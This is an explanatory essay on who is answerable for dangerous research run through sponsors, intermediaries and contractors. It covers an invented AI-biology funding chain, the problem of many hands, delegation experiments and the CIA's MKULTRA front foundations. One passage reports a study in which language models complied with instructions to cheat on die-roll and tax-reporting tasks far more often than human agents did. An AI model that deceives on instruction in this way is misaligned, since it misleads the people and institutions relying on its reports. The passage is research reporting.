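# Accountability for dangerous research carried out through contractors, nominal sponsors and intermediaries

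## Who takes part in outsourced research, and what it means to be answerable

Outsourced research is research that one body wants and pays for and another carries out. It is ordinary in medicine, defence and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Governments give grants to universities, drug companies hire contract laboratories, and AI companies bring in outside firms to test their models. Outsourcing becomes a matter of public safety when the research could cause large-scale harm, because the people who wanted it, the people who did it and the people who know its results may work for different organisations, under different contracts and sometimes in different countries. After an accident or misuse, each of them can say, often truthfully, that somebody else was responsible. Moral philosophy, international law, research grant conditions and liability law all bear on who must answer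 for the work, and they can lead to different conclusions.

### What makes research dangerous

Dangerous-capability research creates, or tests for, the ability to cause large-scale harm. The newest official definition for biology comes from the United States Government's (2026) *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, adopted on 20 July 2026, which bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), "gain of function" alone covers any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, and such changes often occur naturally.

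The word "dangerous" narrows this with a test in two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or vaccination against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
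- making a host population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The work must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as the uncontrolled spread of a disease. An obvious example is an experiment to find out whether a bird influenza virus can acquire the ability to spread between people. If such consequences are only possible, but experts would give them a non-trivial likelihood, the project may receive federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reported that some infectious-disease experts warn that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

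AI has no equally settled definition, but the field includes the same two activities, creating an ability and testing for it. In *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American policy institute RAND, the presenter described an experiment in which trained AI models designed entirely new viruses. Those viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the worry is about the general skill the experiment demonstrated. Her guest, the biologist Steph Guerra, had earlier built up the US government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national-security weaknesses. Such evaluations are meant to be protective, but testers have to draw a harmful ability out of the model to measure it. Testing belongs under the same heading as creation because the testers finish with a record of what worked.

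### The parties, in an invented chain

Suppose a ministry wants to know whether an AI model trained on genetic sequences could help someone make a virus more transmissible. It gives money to a foundation that runs a research programme, and the foundation awards a grant to a university. The university's biologists can design the study but cannot train a large enough model, so the university hires a firm. The firm has the engineers but few chips, so it rents computing power from a reseller, which buys time in other companies' data centres and sells it on.

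The ministry is the sponsor, the body that wants the research done and ultimately pays for it. The university and the firm are performers because each carries out part of the research. The foundation is an intermediary, a party between sponsor and performer. If the foundation appeared in public as the funder while the money and the purpose came from the ministry, it would be a nominal sponsor. Military buyers use the term prime contractor for the firm that holds the contract with the customer and hires subcontractors under it. The university has roughly that role here, although it works under a grant.

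| Party | Money | Control | Knowledge | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Provides all of it | Sets the question; can end the programme | Why it wants the work; little about the method | Decision to fund; agreement with the foundation |
| Foundation | Holds it and passes it on | Chooses the university; can stop payments | The proposal and the progress reports | Grant file, reviews, payments |
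| University | Receives the grant; pays the firm | Designs the study; chooses the firm | The scientific aim; whatever results the firm hands over | Safety review, contract with the firm, study data |
| Firm | Earns a fee | Runs the training and the tests from day to day | What the model can actually do, failed and alarming runs included | Code, logs, test outputs, the model itself |
| Reseller | Earns rent | Can close the account | How much computing power the firm uses, but not for what | Customer details, bills, usage |

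The parties at the top of this chain supply the money and the purpose, while those near the bottom have the technical knowledge. The reseller could halt the work within minutes but knows the least about what the work is. No party has a complete file, so an investigator would have to obtain records from all five separately.

The table does not list the owner of the results because any of the first four parties could own them. The parties settle ownership in each contract along the chain. The university might own the data and the right to publish, while the firm keeps the trained model and the ministry gets a report. Ownership matters when the work is dangerous, because the model is the hazardous product and its owner decides who receives a copy.

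Roles can be hard to assign even when the records are honest. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the international standard for counting spending on research and development (R&D), excludes raising and distributing grant money from research, so by that standard the foundation does no research. The firm's role is harder to classify. The manual separates buying research from buying services in support of one's own research, but says the distinction is not always clear. Depending on the contract, outside engineers who work directly on the university's project may count as the university's "external R&D personnel" or as part of a separate research performer. Eurostat (2022), the EU's statistical office, counts a payment as research funding if it is a direct transfer that is both intended and used for research. A university that applied this literally would record the foundation as its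 source and leave out the ministry. That is good enough for statistics, but an investigator who relied on the entry would not identify the ministry as the sponsor.

### Why sponsors outsource

Most sponsors have no laboratory, and a ministry that hired its own virologists and machine-learning engineers for one study would probably do the study badly. The OECD manual describes special research facilities that governments own and that businesses also use, some of them only a couple of times a year, with continuous upkeep costs. It would make little sense for every user to build one. A contractor that already has staff and machines can also start sooner.

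Dependence on contractors can become hard to reverse. In June 2026 the US Department of War put WuXi AppTec, a large Chinese contract research and manufacturing company, on its list of "Chinese military companies". The company denied that it was one, sued, and won a preliminary injunction in August. *The Double Helix Bind* (2026), an article by lawyers in The Legal 500, judged that American drug makers could not quickly end their reliance on Chinese contract capacity.

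A sponsor may also outsource for independence, in which case it wants the distance itself, because a body that assesses its own programme has a stake in the answer. For this reason, under the United States Government policy, doubtful biology proposals go to an outside review body whose members must confirm that they have no conflict of interest. A long chain is therefore poor evidence of a bad motive, since a sponsor acting in good faith could have built every link in the example.

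### Answerability and enforceability

Accountability here combines a duty to explain one's conduct with somebody else's power to do something about it. DRI's *International Standards on Transparency and Accountability* calls these answerability and enforcement. In public administration, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives a fuller definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a minister, a court, an audit office or a professional body, and it need not be the party that gave the actor its task.

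Writers disagree over whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argued that without possible consequences an actor is only supplying information, though he counted informal consequences such as a ruined reputation. His stricter view seems right for dangerous research, because a firm has little reason to change how it works if nobody can act on its annual report. Publication alone also fails his test, since no particular forum has to read what the firm publishes. International IDEA's *Sanctions, Rewards and Learning* (2017) adds responsiveness, meaning how far officials consult and listen to citizens. This matters mostly for deciding which research a ministry should fund. Bovens left it out because he defined accountability as concerning past conduct.

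Causation, blame and legal liability are different, and the invented chain helps to separate them. Suppose a copy of the trained model leaks from storage the firm rented, and a stranger uses it.

The firm's careless settings caused the leak. The ministry's decision to fund the study was also a cause, in a weaker sense, because without it there would have been no model to leak. Many decisions are causes in this weaker sense, which does little by itself to settle who is answerable. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen, who treated "assigning causality and responsibility" as one task within accountability, alongside applying standards and building the capacity to sanction.

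Blaming somebody requires judging that they acted wrongly given what they knew or should have known. The reseller is among the causes because it supplied the storage, but it deserves no blame if it had no reason to suspect anything.

Liability is what a court can impose, and it does not always match blame. The law sometimes makes a party pay when it was not at fault, and sometimes shields a party that was. Bovens noted that most European countries give public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution. The ministry might therefore be blameworthy and immune from prosecution, but still accountable to a parliament that can force the minister out. The firm might instead meet a liability by paying a settlement, yet escape answerability because it never explains what happened.

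Accountability can also begin before a leak, because an auditor can demand an explanation while the work is still going on, but somebody must have the right to ask. Bovens described democratic government as a series of delegations, from voters to parliament to ministers to officials, in which every party between the two ends is both an actor and a forum. The research chain is similar, with contracts in place of constitutional duties. The university can question the firm, and the foundation can question the university, but the ministry has no contract with the firm and perhaps no right to question it. Each contract also covers only what the party above cared about when it signed. If the foundation asks about budgets and deadlines, and the university asks about data quality, nobody has asked the firm to report what the model turned out to be able to do.

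ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary of the July 2026 policy from the preparedness office of the US health department, describes a standard that creates accountability among researchers, institutions and funding agencies, each of which must attest that the work is not of a prohibited kind. For researchers and institutions, the claim fits Bovens's definition well. The lead scientist attests in writing, a designated official certifies the application, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations in a year. A scientist whose project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must halt it and report within 24 hours. Failure to recognise and report such work can lead to the loss of current funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more.

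Funding agencies must keep records for audit by the White House science and budget offices and send annual reports, but the policy's penalties fall on those who receive the money. The agencies are therefore answerable, but they face much less enforcement than the recipients do. The system is not yet running. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice the US medical research agency issued on 28 July, projects already flagged as potentially dangerous stay paused until detailed requirements exist, and agencies have 120 days to write their guidance.

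### Three ways responsibility becomes unclear

Concealment means that someone deliberately arranges the chain so that outsiders cannot find the sponsor. The CIA did this when it paid for MKULTRA, its Cold War programme of behavioural experiments, through foundations. In the invented chain, the foundation would present the programme as its own and keep its agreement with the ministry secret. The university might then name the wrong sponsor without knowing it. This limits what disclosure rules can do. The United States Government policy obliges key scientists to declare support from all non-federal sources, including indirect support, but they can declare only the support they know about.

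Fragmentation can happen without bad intent. Each party may keep proper records of its own share and answer truthfully when asked, yet no one can say what the whole project amounted to. The long dispute over American grant money that reached the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a subaward was partly about who could produce the laboratory's records. Whether dividing the work also divides the guilt is a separate moral question, which philosophers discuss as the problem of many hands. An overseer can tell fragmentation from concealment by asking each party plain questions. If the true answers together describe the whole project, nobody was hiding it. A sponsor that did not design the confusion but finds it convenient and takes care not to ask falls between the two.

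Gaps between jurisdictions are a different problem, because everyone may know who did what and still no authority has power over the part that matters. American biosafety rules are an example. In August, NIH (2026) compared the current rules with a proposed replacement and explained that the current rules are a condition of its awards and apply to institutions it supports. The proposed replacement would extend the rules to naturally occurring pathogens, but it would still depend on NIH support. The July policy has the same limit. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent checks, and the United States Government acknowledged that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation.

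The policy also has a gap in subject matter. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the policy alludes to the risks of AI without banning its use in hazardous biology; a White House group is to monitor the field instead. If a US federal agency took the ministry's place, the firm's modelling would ordinarily fall outside the prohibition, but the policy would apply if the university then proposed laboratory work to build a virus that the model had designed. If the funder were a private donor and the performers took no federal money, the policy would bind nobody at either stage, although separate laws on listed pathogens and on exports might apply.

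National borders make the problem worse, since a regulator can seldom compel a foreign performer to do anything. One remedy is to regulate the domestic party. American rules in force since January 2025 restrict what US persons may invest in Chinese AI companies, and The Legal 500's *Outbound And Down* (2026) puts the threshold for prohibited deals at 10^24 computational operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. But if the firm in the example were American and the reseller Chinese, the restriction would apparently not cover the transaction, because the firm would be a customer and not an investor.

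## Does dividing the work divide the responsibility?

After a harm with many contributors, each can point out, often correctly, that it did only a small part. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. His subject was government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it becomes difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Research chains raise the same difficulty, and the argument for excusing everyone in them has three steps:

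1. A party is responsible for a harm only if it controlled the work that caused the harm and knew, or should have known, of the danger.
2. In a long chain, no party has both the control and the knowledge.
3. Therefore no party is fully responsible.

In the invented chain of ministry, foundation, university, firm and reseller, suppose the firm's trained model leaks. The ministry can truthfully say that it never handled the model, and the firm can truthfully say that it never chose the question. The argument that dividing the work divides the responsibility still fails, because "control", "knowledge" and "fully" each have a strict meaning and a looser one, and the argument depends on the strict meaning of all three.

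### How much control responsibility requires

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees hold a person responsible for an outcome if she could act intentionally and tell right from wrong, her conduct helped to cause the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative. A sleepwalker who makes a mess is therefore not responsible for it, and neither is a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking her life. These conditions require much less control than the power to settle the outcome alone, which hardly anyone in a chain has.

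They use the NESS test for causation, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An act is a cause if it belongs to a group of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. The ministry's money and the firm's careless storage both pass this test. The firm might offer the excuse that a rival would have taken the contract and been just as careless, but its storage still counts as a cause even if that is true, because it completed the set of conditions behind the actual leak.

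The requirement of an alternative concerns what a party could have done, so a party can meet it without having been able to prevent the harm. The ministry meets it because it could have made its own contribution less likely to lead to a leak, for instance by paying for the study only if the model stayed on machines with no outside connection.

Both works are about individual people, so "the ministry" here stands for the officials who took its decisions. Thompson thought two common shortcuts distort responsibility: making the head of the hierarchy answer for everything, and making the organisation answer collectively. He preferred to ask whether each official's conduct was a cause of the outcome and whether it was voluntary, and to examine the excuses that go with each question. This is slower, but it does not excuse anybody merely because other people were involved.

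The looser meaning of control covers a great many parties, even the supplier of the electricity, so responsibility has to be decided mostly by what each party knew. Braham and van Hees are of limited help with this because they assume that everyone has the relevant knowledge about the decision. In outsourced research, some parties often lack that knowledge.

### Ignorance, and wilful ignorance

The firm's engineers knew what the model could do, and the ministry did not. But the ministry knew it was paying to find out whether a model could help someone make a virus more transmissible. That is enough to foresee the kind of harm that might follow, even without knowing which storage setting would allow it. Dividing up the technical knowledge does not remove this more general knowledge, which was in the proposal from the start.

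What a party knows also depends on what it tries to find out. The reseller's ignorance is a good excuse, but a foundation that files progress reports without reading them has a poor one, because it should have known. Wilful ignorance is worse than either, because the party suspects that something is wrong and deliberately does not check, so that it can later say it did not know.

Criminal courts in the United States and England often treat wilfully ignorant people as if they had known. In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch defends a limited version of this practice, arguing that people who keep themselves ignorant can be as culpable as people who know, but only if their failure to inform themselves was serious enough. That seems a sensible limit for research funders. A charity with four hundred grants cannot read every test log, and nobody should treat it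 as though it had. An official who hears that a model has produced alarming results, and then cancels the meeting at which the firm was going to explain them, has less excuse. The duty to ask should grow with the danger, which a funder of dangerous-capability research learns about when it reads the application.

Some excuses are specific to computing. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of four barriers to accountability in computerised societies: many hands, the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and software companies' practice of keeping ownership of a product while disclaiming liability for it. The firm in the chain could use the last three. It could call the open storage a bug, say that the model produced the dangerous design by itself, and cite a disclaimer in its contract while still owning the model. The first two excuses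 amount to claiming that nobody could have known, and an investigator can check that claim against what the engineers had already seen in testing.

### Why the shares need not add up to one

"No party is fully responsible" may mean that no party is solely responsible. That is usually true in a chain, but it excuses nobody. The argument works only if responsibility is a fixed amount, like a bill, so that each additional party leaves less for the rest.

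Some formal measures do divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) proposed one in *Shifting the Blame*. A party's raw responsibility is the amount by which its action raised an observer's estimate of the probability of the bad outcome, and its share is that amount divided by the total for all parties. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a leak is 1% before the ministry decides, 4% once it funds the study, 10% once the university picks a firm with a poor security record, and 100% once the firm leaves the storage open. The increases are 3, 6 and 90 percentage points, 99 in total, so the ministry's share is about 3%, the university's 6% and the firm's 91%.

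These shares add up to one only because the formula divides by the total. *Blame and Praise* (Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues, 2022) describes another measure, from the economist Engl, that does not divide by the total. In its after-the-fact form, a party's score is the probability that the outcome would have been avoided if that party had acted differently. Without the ministry's money there would have been no model to leak, so the ministry scores one. If we suppose that locking the firm's storage would also have prevented the leak, the firm scores one too. Their scores add up to two, without counting the university.

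Neither measure is a mistake. Bartling and Fischbacher's is useful for comparing how much each party contributed, but less useful for judging how badly each one behaved. If two university officials approve a study that they know to be reckless, and a third then adds a signature, that does not make the first two less reckless. Compensation does have to be divided, since the victim should not collect three times for the same loss, and this may be why it feels natural to divide blame as well.

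The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000). He argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference to the result. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircrew took part that no single crew member changed the outcome. By this reasoning, a grant administrator who knowingly helps to run a reckless programme cannot use the excuse that a colleague would have processed the same forms. Kutz's principle applies less readily to ordinary research accidents, because it depends on an intention to take part in what the others are doing. The reseller intended only to rent out computers. The university did intend to take part in a study, but whether that makes it complicit in a leak depends on whether everyone understood a leak to be one of the study's risks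 or the leak was a lapse by the firm alone.

People can also jointly produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible, which Braham and van Hees call a responsibility void. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, each friend picks one, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither had an option that made the failure less likely. Such voids should be rare in research funding, because a sponsor can nearly always decline or attach conditions.

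Their main result is that, for a large class of decision procedures, if no single person can force every outcome, the procedure can rule out voids only by allowing responsibility to fragment, so that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chairman breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice theory, and Charlie does not. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for the hiring of a man but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist. Only the chairman is responsible for both.

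In the same way, the ministry might be responsible for the model's existence, the university for choosing a careless firm, and the firm for the open storage. If "fully responsible" means responsible for every feature of the disaster, perhaps nobody is, but each feature still has someone responsible for it.

### Should the sponsor always answer in full?

The opposite view is that the sponsor is responsible for everything, however many intermediaries it uses. The sponsor wanted the work, chose to have others do it and could have paid for more care. If it could shed responsibility by signing a contract, every sponsor of dangerous work would have a reason to sign one. Non-delegable duties in law are similar, because a party still owes them after hiring someone else to do the work. The rule would also be simple to apply, because an investigator would know where to start.

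Holding a sponsor as responsible as the performer is hard to justify when the sponsor was deceived. If the firm falsifies its safety reports and the ministry checks them as carefully as anyone reasonably could, blaming both equally ignores the deception, which is the most important fact in the case. Equal blame is also hard to justify when the performer exceeds its instructions. Suppose the ministry pays for a study of one harmless virus and the firm, out of curiosity, trains the model on dangerous ones. The ministry's money is still among the causes, but the ministry sponsored different research.

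A practical objection is also that full responsibility would deter useful research. A ministry that expected to be blamed for every contractor's lapse might stop funding vaccine studies or tests of AI models, or might do the work in-house and do it worse. The strength of this objection depends on what being held responsible involves. Having to explain itself to parliament would deter a ministry much less than having to pay unlimited damages.

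Most of these difficulties concern blame, and they largely disappear if the sponsor's unconditional duty is to explain its decisions. A sponsor can always say why it wanted the work, whom it chose and what it asked to be told. After giving those answers, a ministry that had been deceived would come out of an inquiry fairly well, but a careless one would not. A demanding rule for sponsors would not reduce what performers have to answer for, because shares of responsibility need not add up to one.

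### What people do when they can delegate

Economists have used money games to study whether delegation changes behaviour and whether observers blame people less when they delegate. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which a principal repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Principals tended to pick the agents who gave least away. They could have kept the money without an agent, but hiring one meant they did not have to make the selfish choice themselves.

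Bartling and Fischbacher studied blame by putting students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to A and B and 1 point each to two receivers. A could also hand the choice to B, who could not refuse. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others. The average deductions after an unfair result were as follows.

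| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to a die, which had a 40% chance of an unfair result | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or delegate; A delegated and B chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

A avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by delegating. Delegating to a die worked less well, presumably because there was no other person to blame. Players appeared to understand that delegating reduced punishment, since 56% of them delegated when receivers could punish and 17% when receivers could not. Delegation was also the most profitable choice, earning 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for being fair and 4.73 for being openly unfair. In a version with ten rounds, delegation became more common over time, and receivers did not learn to punish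 it more.

The receivers still gave A about a quarter of the punishment that fell on the two players, although A's share of the responsibility was only 2% by the probability measure. That share was small because most people expected B to be no more selfish than A, so delegating hardly raised the chance of an unfair result. The receivers seem to have blamed A for not choosing the fair split when A could have. A sponsor that hires a firm of average carefulness is in much the same position, and here the receivers' instinct looks better than the probability measure.

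An intermediary can attract blame even without real power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) let players delegate a decision to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes. Players who delegated were punished less than those who made a selfish choice themselves, and the intermediary was punished more than when the player chose directly. This suggests that the public might blame a sponsoring foundation even if it had no real control over the research.

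Anselm and colleagues studied a longer chain, in which five people voted in turn for a fair or an unfair split and the majority won. A recipient who had seen every vote could then punish each voter separately. Recipients punished those who had voted for the unfair split, more so if the vote could still affect the result, and most of all if it decided the result. On average, they punished the first person to vote for the unfair split no more than the others who did, although eye-tracking suggested that they looked most at that voter, if at anyone in particular. In a research chain, the sponsor moves first. But the voters all had equal power, whereas a sponsor sets the question and holds the money, so the result may understate how much blame a sponsor would receive.

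Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, extended this research to machines. In their first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to instruct a simple program to report for them. Of those who had to write an explicit rule for each roll, about 75% were honest, compared with about 50% of those who chose a set of examples for the program to learn from and about 15% of those who only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which may explain some of the drop, but the main findings also held when the team compared the numbers reported. A second study, with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

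People were more willing to ask for cheating when they did not have to do so explicitly. A sponsor that specifies a result and leaves the method to the performer is giving similarly indirect instructions.

The team then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents who were told to cheat fully complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models complied roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Adding an explicit prohibition to the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating most, but did not always stop it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been superseded, so the percentages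 are weak evidence about current systems. The finding about dials and rules does not depend on these models, because the machine agents in that work were simple algorithms.

Other experiments suggest that delegation does not always make people behave worse, and that the details of the game matter a good deal. Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020), in *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, found that people who chose to keep the decision gave recipients less than agents did under delegation, so the selfish players in that setting were the ones who did not delegate. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reported that people behaved about as kindly when another player had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random, scoring 0.53 and 0.55 on an index of prosocial behaviour.

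Laboratory games can isolate the effect of handing over a decision. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, B had no special skill and cost nothing to use, so the usual reasons for outsourcing were absent. The threat of punishment still roughly tripled the rate of delegation, which is good evidence that avoiding blame can be a motive by itself. The experiment does not establish how often ministries or companies act on that motive. The sums were small, the harm was certain and immediate, and the players were strangers with no contracts, auditors or careers to protect. The receivers also knew exactly who had decided what, which investigators of a research accident seldom know at first. Outside the laboratory, good records could make blame harder to shift, and secrecy could make it easier. The games also measure only whom people punish, and people do not always punish those they ought to.

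### The same chain with three different funders

Suppose first that the ministry reads the proposal, pays the foundation and requests nothing except a final summary. The university asks the firm only about data quality. The firm finds that the model is alarmingly good at its task, tells nobody and leaves the storage open. The firm is plainly responsible because it had both control and knowledge. The ministry did not know about the results, but it was negligent because it knew what the study was for and could have required a report of any dangerous finding. It would be wilfully ignorant only if it had also suspected something and preferred not to hear, and the evidence for that would be a warning that someone received and did not follow up.

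Now suppose the ministry does ask, and the firm lies. The contracts require every alarming result to be reported up the chain, but the firm hides its worst test runs from the university, which passes on a clean report in good faith. Most of the blame belongs to the firm. The ministry should still explain why it relied on the firm's own account, and for work this dangerous it would have done better to pay independent testers to repeat a few of the tests. If it did so and the firm deceived them too, it is hard to see what more anyone could fairly ask of the ministry. The ministry's position changes once it learns the truth, because it then knows what the firm hid and can end the programme.

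In the last version the ministry forbids reports. There can be a good reason for this, since a written account of what worked is itself hazardous and every copy can leak. The ministry can limit the copies and still keep its oversight if the information has a safer route to someone with the power to stop the work, such as a briefing in a secure room for a named official. Otherwise it has arranged its own ignorance, the benefit of which officials sometimes call plausible deniability, and it should answer for the work as though it knew what the reports would have contained. The ban does not excuse the firm either, because its engineers know what the model can do and can refuse to go on.

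## Research paid for through a sponsor in name only

A ministry that forbids reports keeps its own officials from learning what the research has found. It can also hide from outsiders that it wanted the research, by paying through a nominal sponsor that signs the award letters and that researchers thank in their papers. The best-documented example is MKULTRA, a research programme on controlling human behaviour that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran from 1953 to 1964.

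### Hidden funders and merely private ones

Several lawful arrangements look like nominal sponsorship from outside. An anonymous donor is not named publicly, but the university knows that the donor is anonymous, and its fundraising office usually knows who it is. Under a classified contract, the work is secret, but the university knows who the customer is, such as the air force. A foundation that openly spends government money and picks its own projects is an ordinary intermediary, even if all its money came from a ministry.

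An overseer can often tell a nominal sponsor from an anonymous gift or a classified contract by asking the researcher who the work is for. A researcher with an anonymous gift will say she does not know, one with a classified contract will name the customer or decline to answer, and one with a nominal sponsor will name the wrong body in good faith. In one milder case, some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the AI benchmark FrontierMath learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for it, although the organisation that hired them was real and ran the project itself.

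Hiding the sponsor is also different from deceiving research subjects. The American doctors who deliberately infected people with syphilis in Guatemala in the 1940s worked under an official Public Health Service grant, but they still deceived their subjects. MKULTRA involved both kinds of deception, but not always in the same project.

### How the CIA's money reached the laboratories

The CIA's main nominal sponsor in the behavioural sciences was the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, later renamed the Human Ecology Fund. Its founder, Harold Wolff, was an eminent Cornell neurologist who had treated the son of the CIA's director, Allen Dulles. Wolff incorporated his CIA-funded study group as the Society in 1955, according to Marks's *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate*, a history that draws on CIA papers released under the Freedom of Information Act. One of the Society's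 first projects was to examine 100 Chinese refugees, ostensibly to study disease but actually to find and prepare some who could return to China as agents.

The Society was at first a poor cover for the CIA. It occupied an expensive Manhattan town house with safes, guards and hidden microphones. The MKULTRA staff, under the chemist Sidney Gottlieb, took over the Society in 1955, removed the safes and microphones, and tried with little success to attract other funders. In 1957 they ended its formal tie to Cornell, whose administrators had become uneasy. One CIA official had also written that, to work as a cover, the Society "must be given more established stature in the research community". It acquired a board with well-known outside members, and a staff of four whose salaries the CIA paid. Gottlieb and his superiors still made the major decisions.

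The Society could then fund people who would never have taken a CIA contract. It also made grants for research of no intelligence value, and one CIA source later explained that these gave the Society legitimacy and made eminent scholars grateful. Such grants make oversight much harder, because a reviewer who sampled the Society's awards might well have found only respectable social science.

The Geschickter Fund for Medical Research, run by a pathologist at Georgetown University, served a similar purpose in medicine. The CIA gave $375,000 through the fund towards a new research building at Georgetown's hospital. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a joint hearing, shows that the gift qualified for matching federal funds because it appeared to be private. The hospital did not know the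 true source, and presumably neither did the officials who matched the gift. The CIA's general counsel had written an opinion that the contribution was legal. Admiral Stansfield Turner, who had become the CIA's director that year, told the senators that he would find it very questionable if it happened today.

Other foundations also made grants with CIA money. The Church Committee, the Senate's 1975–76 inquiry into the intelligence agencies, examined 700 grants of more than $10,000 made between 1963 and 1966 by 164 foundations, excluding Ford, Rockefeller and Carnegie. At least 108 of the grants involved CIA money. The CIA preferred genuine foundations to ones it controlled because genuine ones were a more plausible cover. A foundation can therefore be the real sponsor of most of its grants and only the nominal sponsor of the rest, and checking that it exists and keeps honest accounts will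 not show which are which.

### Who took part, and who knew

Turner gave the fullest count at the 1977 hearing, saying that the surviving files covered 149 subprojects and named 185 researchers and assistants outside the government, along with 80 institutions. He listed 44 colleges or universities, 15 research foundations and companies, 12 hospitals or clinics and 3 prisons, but did not classify the other six institutions. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the health subcommittee, gave the number of institutions as 86.

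Many of the subprojects were not experiments on people. Some paid for library searches and conference attendance, and four dealt with stage magicians' tricks. Of those that studied drugs or alcohol, 14 definitely used volunteers, 19 probably did, and 6 tested people without their knowledge. The CIA could not rule out that some of the 19 had also tested people without their knowledge. The files did not show the purpose of three subprojects.

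In 1963 the CIA's Inspector General described a funding system that, in his words, "buys a piece" of the specialist. The CIA made annual grants to specialists in the name of an apparent research foundation, which concealed the agency's interest from their institutions. Specialists could publish their findings, apart from any military implications, and account for their spending in the normal way. Key people received top secret clearance and learned who was paying, but were not usually told about parallel research in their own field.

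Turner, by contrast, testified that most of the people and institutions were unaware of CIA sponsorship. The two accounts could both be true if each project had one or two leaders who knew and a larger group of assistants, colleagues and administrators who did not. But on some projects, none of the researchers knew. In 1957 the Society gave a contract to two Rutgers University sociologists to study the Hungarian revolt of the previous year. One of them, Jay Schulman, interviewed disillusioned Communists who had fled to western Europe. He learned almost twenty years later that the CIA had paid his way and read his confidential interviews. Schulman, who was close to Marxism himself, told Marks that he would never have taken part had he known.

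A veteran of MKULTRA dismissed this complaint. He said left-wing scholars were glad of the money and nobody had asked them to do anything they would not normally have done. But he admitted that Schulman would have refused if the CIA had identified itself, which is why it had not. His defence also leaves out the refugees, whom Schulman had promised confidentiality on behalf of a university study. The secret sponsorship made that promise false without his knowledge. A hidden funder can therefore wrong people even when the research is harmless and the researcher is honest.

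Schulman also blamed himself a little for not asking where the money came from, which seems too harsh. When Wolff hired an anthropologist who then failed to get a security clearance, he lied to her about the source of the funds. A duty to ask does little good when the only person who can answer is part of the deception. It would have been more useful for someone at the university to ask the Society where its own income came from and insist on seeing evidence.

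### The inspection of 1963 and the destruction of 1973

The Inspector General's report is the one clear case of oversight working while the programme was running. It warned that many medical authorities considered such research unethical, that some of the activities might be illegal, and that testing on unsuspecting Americans put citizens' rights at risk. As a result, the CIA stopped the unwitting testing of US citizens, and Turner said the report led directly to the end of the programme in 1964. But all of this happened inside the agency. The patients and the universities heard nothing about it and, as far as anyone could later establish, neither did Congress.

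The report also recorded that the usual practice was "to maintain no records of the planning and approval of test programs". In January 1973 the CIA destroyed most of the records it did have. Kennedy told the hearing that Richard Helms, then the director, had ordered this, while Turner attributed the order to the retiring head of the technical office, acting with the director's authorisation. When senators began asking questions in 1975, most of those involved had left the agency, and Kennedy complained that nobody could be found who remembered the details.

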